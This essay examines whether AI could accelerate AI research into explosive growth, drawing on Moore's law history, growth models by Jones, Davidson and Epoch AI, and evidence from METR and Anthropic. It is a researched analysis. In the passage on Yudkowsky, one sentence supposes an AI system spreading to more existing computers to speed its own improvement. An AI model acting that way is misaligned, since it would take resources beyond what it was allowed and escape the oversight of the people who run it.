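*Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) describes massive research efforts that now yield small gains, even as chip makers struggle to meet demand. If so, the effort needed for each doubling of density has probably risen well beyond what Bloom and colleagues measured up to 2014, and their r of 5 may be too high for the next decade. TSMC still maintains that Moore's law is alive, which is reasonable if the law means steady improvement of some kind.

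### AI chips are still improving quickly

The slowdown in density has not yet caused a similar slowdown in the performance per dollar of AI chips. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that this has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 66%. The estimate is based on the chips that companies bought up to the end of 2025, weighted by spending. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then jumped as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

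Three years of data with one big jump can't show whether progress is accelerating, but a longer comparison helps a little. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, that is also an improvement of 49% a year. Two chips are a small sample, but nothing here suggests that AI's recent help with design has raised the rate.

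Performance per watt has followed a similar path, doubling about every two years according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Better manufacturing accounts for only part of this. TSMC's own figure for its manufacturing technology, reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14*, works out to an efficiency gain of about 15% a year.

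| Measure | Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 41% | 2 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| AI chip performance per watt | up to 2024 | 40% | 2 years |
| TSMC manufacturing, efficiency | decade to A14 | 15% | 5 years |
| TSMC manufacturing, density | 2025–2028, planned | 6% | 11 years |

Much of the difference between the AI chips and the manufacturing technology comes from design. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* credits specialised designs for AI as well as rising transistor counts. An AI chip devotes most of its area to the few kinds of arithmetic that neural networks need. Some of these gains are hard to repeat, because designers can remove an unneeded circuit only once. Epoch AI's measure uses the peak performance on a chip's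 specification sheet, which real programs often don't reach.

So the feedback loop now depends more on design than it did when most gains came from shrinking transistors. This could make AI design tools more valuable, since they are better suited to architecture and circuit layout than to experiments in a chip factory. It also means the long record of Moore's law, which came largely from manufacturing research, may be a poor guide to how much designers can improve a chip when the transistors barely change.

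### Engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them

People draw opposite conclusions from this history. Some argue that the loop has run for half a century without producing runaway progress, so AI is only its latest stage and there's no reason to expect acceleration now. Robin Hanson argued more generally, in a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, that factors can encourage one another in a loop without making growth accelerate.

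Yudkowsky argues that the loop was never closed, because people remained the slow step. In the 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asks what would have happened if Intel's engineers had been stuck with computers from 1998, or had received sealed computers from 2018 that contained no knowledge from the future. Yudkowsky guessed that either change would have shifted the 18-month doubling time by only about a month, because the engineers' thinking and the building of factories would have taken as long as before.

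A commenter objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could have linked many old computers together, but conceded that simulating the physics of new manufacturing techniques might be a problem. The commenter was probably right about the old computers, but this weakens the main argument only a little. A project can depend on a tool even when a better version of the tool would hardly speed it up, just as a writer needs a keyboard but won't finish a novel twice as fast with a better one.

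Yudkowsky then imagines that the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. Each doubling of chip speed also doubles the speed of their thinking, so the next doubling takes half as much calendar time. Starting from a doubling time of 18 months, chip speed again follows the hyperbola, which impossibly reaches infinity after 36 months. Even a setback that took ten years of engineering work to overcome would last only about eight weeks if the engineers were running 64 times as fast.

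In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested to Yudkowsky that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as their designers got better, which would keep Moore's law on its old schedule. Yudkowsky thought that would be a strange coincidence, but he had no direct measure of the difficulty. Bloom and colleagues later estimated that each doubling makes the next roughly 14% harder. At that rate, engineers whose speed doubles each time should need much less time for each doubling than for the one before.

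That conclusion holds only if everything else in the process speeds up too. The engineers in the 2008 scenario also have robots with fast sensors and fast hands, and an economy that runs at the same speed to buy the chips and pay for the factories. In real chip research, engineers have to etch silicon, wait for it, measure it and find out why it failed. If these steps take half of the time, Amdahl's law limits even infinitely fast engineers to doubling the pace. Yudkowsky came to a similar view of the factories, and by 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to matter much in an intelligence explosion. An AI system would do better to improve its algorithms or spread to more existing computers than to wait for new chips.

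Yudkowsky is right that the history of Moore's law doesn't test a loop without people in it. Apart from a few recent demonstrations, engineers have done a large share of the design work on every chip, and companies kept hiring more engineers. The history does rule out the simplest argument for acceleration, that growth must speed up because computers help design computers. It also provides an estimate of how fast the work got harder, which economists use to model what happens when machines replace researchers. It can't show how much of the work machines will be able to take over, or whether each doubling will still be only 14% harder than the last as transistors approach the size of atoms.

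Better evidence would come from a period in which chips kept improving at the old rate while companies stopped increasing their spending on human researchers. Since 1971, the industry has made fast progress, but its research budget has also grown.

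## When does a feedback loop accelerate, and when does it fade?

A feedback loop accelerates when each improvement speeds up the next one by more than it makes the next one harder. The simplest example is a program that does all the research on itself. Let S be the program's quality, measured by how much work it does on a given computer, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

The left side is the increase in S per unit of time. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, S^(−β), so the outcome depends on β. If β is 0, the growth rate is constant and S grows exponentially. If β is below 0, the growth rate rises as the program improves, which makes growth hyperbolic. If β is above 0, the growth rate falls as the program improves, and the loop fades.

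When S starts at 1 and β isn't 0, the solution is S = (1 + βt)^(1/β). For β = −0.5 this equals 1/(1 − t/2)², which reaches infinity at t = 2. For β = 0.5 it equals (1 + t/2)², which keeps rising but by a shrinking percentage each year. The curves are easier to compare by their doubling times, because each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. The table gives the years per doubling, with one unit of time set to ten years so that all three programs start out growing by 10% a year.

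| Doubling | β = −0.5 | β = 0 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5.9 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| 2nd | 4.1 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| 3rd | 2.9 | 6.9 | 16.6 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 6.9 | 23.4 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 6.9 | 33.1 |

With β at −0.5, infinitely many doublings take a total of 20 years. The first ten doublings take 620 years with β at 0.5, compared with 69 years under exponential growth. Each doubling in the fading program takes longer than the last, but the program never hits a ceiling, so its path isn't an S-curve.

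A hyperbolic loop can also take a very long time to accelerate noticeably. The time to infinity is 1 divided by the product of the initial growth rate and −β. If β were −0.05 instead of −0.5, that time would be 200 years, and the growth rate would only double, from 10% to 20%, in the first century.

### The penalties for crowding and for harder ideas

People do most research, so a realistic equation needs to include them. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of the industrial countries contradicts this and proposed a modified model, which most later work on the loop builds on. Its research equation is

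growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of a technology, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The other two numbers are penalties.

The exponent λ, usually between 0 and 1, measures how much crowding slows research, with lower values meaning a larger penalty. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains the penalty by comparing research with ordinary production. A company that doubles all its inputs can always at least double its output by repeating what it already does. But when two research teams do the same work, they produce two copies of one blueprint, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

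The exponent β is the penalty for ideas getting harder to find, which Bloom and colleagues estimated at only 0.2 for chips. Their equation had no penalty for crowding, which is the same as setting λ to 1.

When crowding is included, growth is steady if A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research, and it equals 1/β when λ is 1.

If research effort stops growing, R^λ becomes constant. The research equation then has the same form as the equation for the self-improving program, with a positive β, so growth fades. Companies can postpone this by moving more people into research, but not forever. In Jones's model, long-run growth therefore depends on things economists usually take as given, such as population growth.

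### Replacing researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI does all the research, the research is on AI software, and the number of chips is fixed. An improvement that halves the computing each AI researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Research effort then rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes θ × S^(λ−β). Ideas get harder to find as quickly as they did for people, but every improvement also enlarges the research workforce. The loop accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

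AI might do only part of the work. A common assumption is that total effort is proportional to S^f × L^(1−f), where L is the number of human researchers and f is the automation share. Doubling the AI workforce then multiplies research effort by 2^f. If the number of human researchers stays constant, the loop accelerates when f × r is above 1.

For example, take λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, so that r is 1.5.

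| Share of research done by AI | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.41 |
| 50% | 1.09 |
| 67% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.84 |

In this example, the feedback loop still fades when a laboratory automates half of its research, but much more slowly than before. Somewhere past the point where two-thirds of the research is automated, the loop begins to accelerate, even though ideas are no easier to find and the penalty for crowding hasn't changed.

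But AI might change the penalties themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) considers two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is the burden of knowledge, which means that people have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier of their field. An AI system that could absorb far more of the existing knowledge than any person might largely escape this problem. The other is that researchers find the easy ideas first, which leaves only harder ones for later researchers, however smart they are. So β might fall when AI takes over research, but there is little reason to expect it to fall to zero.

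The crowding penalty could get worse if the research workforce grows very quickly. A laboratory that hires a few more people each year has time to work out how to divide the work, but one that suddenly gains a million AI researchers may not have enough separate useful questions for them. Trammell describes the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work as a missing parameter in models of technological development, and argues that limits on this ability could delay an explosion even after full automation. If the ability improves as quickly as the workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If it doesn't, the value of λ in these calculations is too high, because economists estimated it when research was growing much more slowly.

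Aghion and colleagues also developed a forerunner of the newer models. They distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a particular date. If machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate, the explosion is Type I. If machines do all the research and r is above 1, it is Type II.

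Output can reach infinity in finite time even without full automation. In one of their examples, machines do half of the tasks in production and half of those in research, and β is 0.5. This outcome then occurs if doubling the level of technology, with labour and capital held constant, raises output by more than about 41%. Jones later marked a step in the published proof as wrong and credited Trammell with a correct one, so the result stands.

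### Software, hardware, general research and output

The example of the self-improving program leaves out most of the economy. AI software runs on chips, which companies buy with money that comes from what the economy produces. Davidson and colleagues put these links into one model with three research sectors, covering AI software, computing hardware and all other technology, and a fourth sector that produces goods and services. AI can do some share of the tasks in each sector.

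The sectors share a stock of AI labour, the total amount of work that all AI systems can do. AI labour grows when software gets more efficient, when a dollar buys a better chip, or when the economy has more money to spend on chips. The model therefore has two kinds of feedback. In the technological kind, AI labour improves the software and hardware that supply more AI labour. In the economic kind, AI labour raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

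Growth becomes explosive, which Davidson and colleagues define as faster than exponential, if

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

Each f is the share of a sector's tasks that AI does, and the sectors are production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and general research (A). Each r is the return to research in a sector, and 1−α is labour's share of national income.

Tracing the effects of a 1 per cent rise in AI labour around the loop makes the formula easier to understand. In production, AI does a share fY of the tasks, so output eventually rises by fY per cent. If the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, it can buy fY per cent more of them. In software research, effort rises by fS per cent and software improves by fS × rS per cent, which adds the same percentage to AI labour. Hardware works the same way, because better chips supply more AI labour for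 the same money.

General research raises the economy's TFP by fA × rA per cent. A more productive economy builds more machinery and buildings, which raise output again, so we also divide by labour's share to account for this extra investment. The richer economy then spends more on chips.

The sum is the total further increase in AI labour that results from the original 1% increase. If it is 0.6%, the next round adds 0.36%, the one after that adds 0.22%, and the increases keep shrinking, for a total of 2.5% including the original 1%. If the sum is more than 1%, each round is bigger than the last.

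### Why the threshold is only 13%

Davidson and colleagues use returns to research of about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research, and have labour receiving 60% of national income. The table shows what each sector adds to the sum if AI does all the sector's tasks, and how much automation it would take to reach the threshold if AI worked only in that sector.

| Where AI does the work | Contribution at full automation | Automation needed to reach 1 |
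|---|---|---|
| Production | 1.00 | 100% |
| Software research | about 1.00 | about 100% |
| Hardware research | 5.00 | 20% |
| General research | 0.53 | impossible on its own |
| All four sectors equally | 7.53 | 13% |

So growth can become explosive when AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector. Hardware supplies two-thirds of the total. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, that automating hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating the production of final goods. The condition itself implies that the effect is five times as large. Automating hardware research has about nine times the effect of automating general research, so they may have mixed up the two comparisons.

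Davidson and colleagues also calculate from the model that automating 8% of tasks, well below the threshold, would double the economy's long-run growth rate. A loop that returns half of each gain doubles the original effect, while one that returns nine-tenths multiplies it by ten, so the last few percentage points of automation matter far more than the first few.

Much of the debate concerns AI that improves its own code, yet fully automated software research would sit almost exactly at the threshold, with r at about 1. If r were slightly higher, software would grow hyperbolically even without new chips or a richer economy, but the loop would fade if r were slightly lower. People who disagree about an intelligence explosion in software may therefore disagree mostly about whether r is 0.8 or 1.2.

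The 13% threshold for equal automation is sensitive to the estimate of r for hardware, which rests on transistor counts up to 2014. Transistor density has since improved much more slowly. If r for hardware were 2.5, the threshold would rise to 20%, and hardware research alone would need 40% automation. If r were 1, the threshold for equal automation would be 28%. These thresholds are still well short of full automation, so the basic result doesn't depend on an exceptionally high r for hardware.

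A more serious difficulty is that software took over far more than 20% of chip designers' old tasks decades ago, and chip progress didn't become hyperbolic. Possibly this is because older design tools did their tasks without becoming a workforce that companies could expand at will. But the mismatch probably has more to do with how the model combines tasks. In its basic version, work that AI does well can make up for work that people do slowly, and an automated task stays just as important however cheap it gets. In a real design team, once computers can route wires almost for free, more routing doesn't help, and the remaining human tasks limit how fast the team can work.

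Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification makes the 13% surprisingly low, and they consider such bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI. They also find that growth can still be explosive with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The automated share of work would then have to keep rising quickly, whereas a fixed 13% is enough in the basic model.

### How a loop could explode in six years

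The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but estimating when requires a simulation. In the simulation that has attracted the most attention, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. Under those assumptions, simulated output becomes infinite within six years.

With those shares, software contributes about 1 to the condition, which is only enough to reach the threshold. Hardware adds 0.25, production 0.05 and general research 0.03, for a total of about 1.33. With the extra 5%, the explosion requires r for software to be above only about 0.67, rather than 1 or more.

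The simulation's speed comes largely from its starting point. Davidson and colleagues calibrate it to recent trends in AI, which are extremely fast by economic standards. According to their summary, the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Starting from such rates, even a modest acceleration soon produces implausibly large numbers. But when automation only just passes the threshold, the model may take many decades to reach infinity.

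The six-year figure is too uncertain to treat as a forecast. Davidson and colleagues take their returns to research from Bloom and colleagues and, for software, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Their value of r for software rests on data that go back only to 2012, while the chip data cover 43 years. Software is so close to the threshold that an error of a third in either direction would matter a lot.

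The simulation also leaves out the bottlenecks and uses investment rates that Davidson and colleagues regard as unrealistic. The investment rate controls how fast extra output becomes extra chips, so it strongly affects the date. In the equations, a research gain produces a better AI system almost immediately, although a new model or chip actually takes months or years.

The economic feedback may also be weaker than the model suggests because extra output funds more research only if somebody expects to profit from that research. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which machines do the first stage of each innovation and people do the second. As innovations follow one another more quickly, each new product earns money for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. In the extreme case, companies have no reason to pay for the human stage, and growth tapers off. Governments or AI laboratories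 with other motives might still pay for it, but that funding wouldn't be automatic.

Davidson and colleagues call their result a statement about possibility, which seems right. Their condition identifies what to measure and shows that explosive growth doesn't require AI to do everything. Their six-year simulation adds much less because it depends on assumptions they don't expect to hold exactly.

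### A richer model with ceilings and delays

*GATE* (2025) describes an Epoch AI model that tries to include more of these complications. Hardware and software follow research equations like the one Jones proposed, but each also has a ceiling. The rate of progress is scaled by the share of doublings that remain, so hardware that has used up half of its possible doublings improves at half the rate it otherwise would. Companies that expand their stock of chips very quickly face sharply rising costs, and about 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Heat limits how much computing the Earth can support.

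GATE also models how automation happens, while the condition in Davidson and colleagues' paper takes the automation shares as given. In GATE, once the computing used to train an AI system passes a starting level, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of human work, until AI can do all of it. AI systems raise output as digital workers, and an imaginary planner decides how much of that output to invest in AI. The tasks are also harder to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of about 0.6 in the default settings, so slow human work does hold back the rest.

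Despite these brakes, growth in GATE is very fast. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world output can grow by more than 20% a year once AI is able to do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks. This is much higher than the 13% threshold in Davidson and colleagues' model, but that threshold marks the point at which growth starts to accelerate without limit, even if it is still slow.

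Epoch AI tried three optional changes to its model to make the results less extreme: investors are unsure how much work AI will ever do, companies capture only some of the benefits of their research, and workers can't move to new tasks. With all three changes, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it passes 30% around full automation.

Unlike the model by Davidson and colleagues, GATE holds general technology constant, so AI can't do research that makes medicine, materials or farming more productive. *GATE* explains that letting AI improve general technology would often make growth hyperbolic. The planner would then have to choose between different paths to infinite consumption, which the method can't handle. But leaving out this feedback removes one of the main ways AI could keep growth accelerating. Models without it usually predict that growth levels off at a high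 rate after full automation, because the economy can then grow only by adding digital workers and machines.

The model's investment predictions are hard to believe. It implies that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, roughly a quarter of world output. The reasoning is that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so a technology that could do all their work would be worth an enormous investment in advance. Potlogea and Ho think the world may be investing too little, but admit they can't fully explain the gap between the model and reality. They also call the model's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI advises treating the results as a qualitative description, not as precise predictions.

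Two different models predict explosive growth, but their agreement does little to make it more likely, because both predictions depend mostly on the same assumption, that companies can buy chips to do the work of people. Human labour grows slowly because raising and training people takes decades. If AI can replace it task by task, most growth models will predict a large acceleration, whatever else they include. GATE's main contribution is showing that rising investment costs and moderate bottlenecks don't easily cancel this effect.

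### Fast progress can still be fading

These models also show that the speed of progress is a poor sign of whether a loop accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) separates speed from acceleration with a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. Burtsev starts with how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research. This is multiplied by the fraction of the gain that survives testing and integration into the next system, then divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If the result is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next.

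For example, suppose that the potential gain is 0.9, half of it survives, and the rate at which research gets harder is 0.6. The reproduction number is then 0.75, so improvements fade. If the laboratory gets better at checking and using what its AI systems produce, so that 80% of the gain survives, the number rises to 1.2 and the loop crosses the threshold, even if the AI itself is no more capable.

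In Burtsev's basic model, more computing power or more human researchers can make progress faster without changing this number, because they speed up the gains and the rise in difficulty equally. A laboratory can therefore advance very quickly while its loop is fading. Conversely, a loop whose number has just passed 1 may grow so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress. The number may drop back below 1 later, when research in the current approach to AI gets harder.

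Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can pass the threshold together even if none would do so alone. Suppose each of two identical laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's published research, software and former employees. Their combined number is 1.1. An estimate from inside one company would leave out this effect, and so would an estimate of r that assumed outside ideas required no resources to produce.

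Burtsev argues for measuring separately, over several development cycles, how strong the feedback is and how much harder further progress becomes. For software, that means finding out how much AI currently adds to research and how much of that gain carries over into the next model. Rapid benchmark gains alone can't show whether the loop will accelerate or fade, because a laboratory can produce them by spending more.

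## Is AI already speeding up AI software research enough to sustain itself?

AI is already speeding up AI research, at least at one leading company, but probably not by enough to keep progress accelerating without more researchers and chips. The evidence that the speedup falls short is thin. Testing this requires knowing how much research output rises when a model gets slightly better, which nobody has measured directly. Economists estimate it from trials with programmers, surveys, counts of code and benchmark scores.

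### Programmers with and without AI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran the best-known trial of whether AI speeds up software developers in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (uncertainty range 2% to 39%; METR 2026), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

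The follow-up, which began in August 2025, used better tools and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI this time, and new recruits took 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect.

The new figures probably understate the gain, because the people who benefited most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some developers refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some people from joining. It considers the results very weak evidence about the size of the speedup and is redesigning the study. So there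 is no reliable trial of the tools that programmers use now, and estimates for 2026 come from weaker methods.

### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

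The two measures differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose AI lets a researcher build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week. The time saving is large, but if the researcher would never have spent a week on the dashboard, the real gain is only what the dashboard is worth.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, gave lower answers than any other group.

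Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports higher figures. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of that code.

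In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The 26% isn't the same as the automation share in a growth model, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Claude also does many of the tasks in work that people lead. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who was leading.

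Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated how much a researcher's total output would rise with eight times as much code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, then in the simplest model output rises with the square root of the amount of code, or about 2.8 times. The result barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for the rest of the job. If the other work were a strict bottleneck, for example, researchers would have had no reason to write more than twice as much code, however fast coding became. They wrote eight times as much, which suggests the extra code was useful.

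Other adjustments lower the estimate. AI probably speeds up routine code more than critical code, and adjusting for that gives a range of about 2.3 to 2.7. If AI also uses 1.8 times as many lines of code to do the same thing, a rough figure from METR's first trial, the range falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's best guess is 2.5.

All this assumes that researchers write code only when it helps their research, and Kwa admits they may also write it because it has become fun. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that, by one engineer's estimate, would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on them, so they shouldn't be counted as four years of progress. Epoch AI's study of code written with AI similarly treats the implied speedup as an upper limit on the time saved.

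Research progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on researchers' output. Kwa uses a formula in which progress rises with labour to the power 0.55 and computing to the power 0.45. Under this formula, if computing power stays the same, researchers who produce 2.8 times as much make progress only 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes a 3.5-fold gain in output. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts the fourfold gain and guesses that doubling the pace would take about a fivefold one. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about 40-fold, which Redwood considers far too high. People can therefore agree on how much AI helps researchers and still disagree widely on how much it speeds up AI progress.

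### Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast

One can look at how quickly the models improve instead of estimating productivity. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to examine internal data and interview about 15 employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

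METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The uncertainty range is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. The figure dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

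METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It is more confident that faster growth in the computing used for training didn't cause it, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A summary by Globaia says the gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

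Anthropic had reached a slightly lower figure in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report described the speedup from AI as large but less than twofold, while a private version gave a central estimate just below 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

The pace of AI progress could double for reasons other than a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score from any developer began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Coding agents were not yet in wide use, and the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. A new training method can apparently almost double the pace even when AI does little of the research. The acceleration at Anthropic may well be different,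 but the evidence for a difference depends heavily on METR's figure of 80%, which is a guess based on largely unpublished evidence. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at other tasks.

### Do algorithms improve threefold or tenfold a year?

To tell whether the loop can sustain itself, economists also need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. The usual starting point is Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate that efficiency roughly tripled every year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the uncertainty range as a doubling every 5 to 14 months, or a 1.8- to 5.3-fold improvement per year.

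The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers also improve models afterwards, by fine-tuning them or giving them tools. Forethought cites an analysis which found that one such improvement often raised performance in its domain as much as using five times the computing for training. Estimates for the whole process should therefore be higher. Cunningham and colleagues list two, one from 2025 in which efficiency multiplies by 3.5 each year and one from 2026 in which it multiplies by 10. Over three years, training would become about 43 times as efficient at the lower rate and 1,000 times as efficient at the higher rate.

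The estimates differ so much partly because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers calculate it as a residual, like TFP, by estimating how much a model's extra training compute should have improved it and attributing the rest of the improvement to algorithms. AI companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, and any error in the compute figures carries over into the efficiency estimate.

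The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that pretraining efficiency improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some new algorithms, then, help mainly when a developer has a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which a model's capability is its training computing multiplied by either its algorithmic efficiency or its training computing, whichever is smaller. If computing is 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless computing also increases.

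If real algorithms behaved like that, a loop that improved only software would soon stall. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train large models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people or AI systems limited to a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for other kinds of improvement, as university laboratories already do. The finding is based on research done during a boom in computing power, and it isn't clear how far it would apply if the boom ended.

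### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues turn these estimates into a test. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. The strength of the loop is the product of three elasticities, each of which measures how much one thing responds to another:

- how much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort increases
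- how much AI capability, measured by the ECI, improves when algorithmic efficiency increases
- how much research effort increases when AI capability improves

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

The first elasticity is r, the returns to research. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of effort has doubled efficiency and r is 1. To estimate the second elasticity, they compare the ECI scores of models trained with different amounts of computing. Doubling the computing adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

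There is almost no evidence on the third elasticity, which measures how much each added point raises research effort, so the paper calculates how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Doubling research effort doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points must then double research effort again, so each point must raise it by about 15%, or closer to 17% with exact compounding.

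Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the strength of the loop from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point multiplied it by the sixteenth root of 4, a gain of about 9%. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold.

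A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At a strength of 0.56, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows about 2.3 times as fast as it would from adding researchers and chips alone (1 / (1 − 0.56)). But if companies stopped adding researchers and chips, progress would slow down.

### How far to trust the 9%

Some of the assumptions make the estimate too high. The staff reported their own productivity, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. They also reported their output, whereas the model's input should be total research effort, including computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The calculation also combines numbers for different AI models, because the staff were judging Mythos Preview and the 16 points end at Opus 4.8.

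Other assumptions may make the 9% estimate too low. It is an average over more than a year, and AI's usefulness in research seems to have grown mostly towards the end. Kwa notes that the code merged per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, the loop would have been at the threshold during that time. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to keep rising.

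The largest uncertainty may be the rate of algorithmic progress. The table shows how strong the loop would be at different rates of progress and with different gains in research productivity over the 16 points, if research effort tripled each year. The twofold gain is the top of METR's survey range, and 2.5 is Kwa's estimate.

| Gain in research productivity | Efficiency grows 2.5 times a year | 3 times | 3.5 times | 10 times |
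|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 2.5 times | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 4 times | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.18 |

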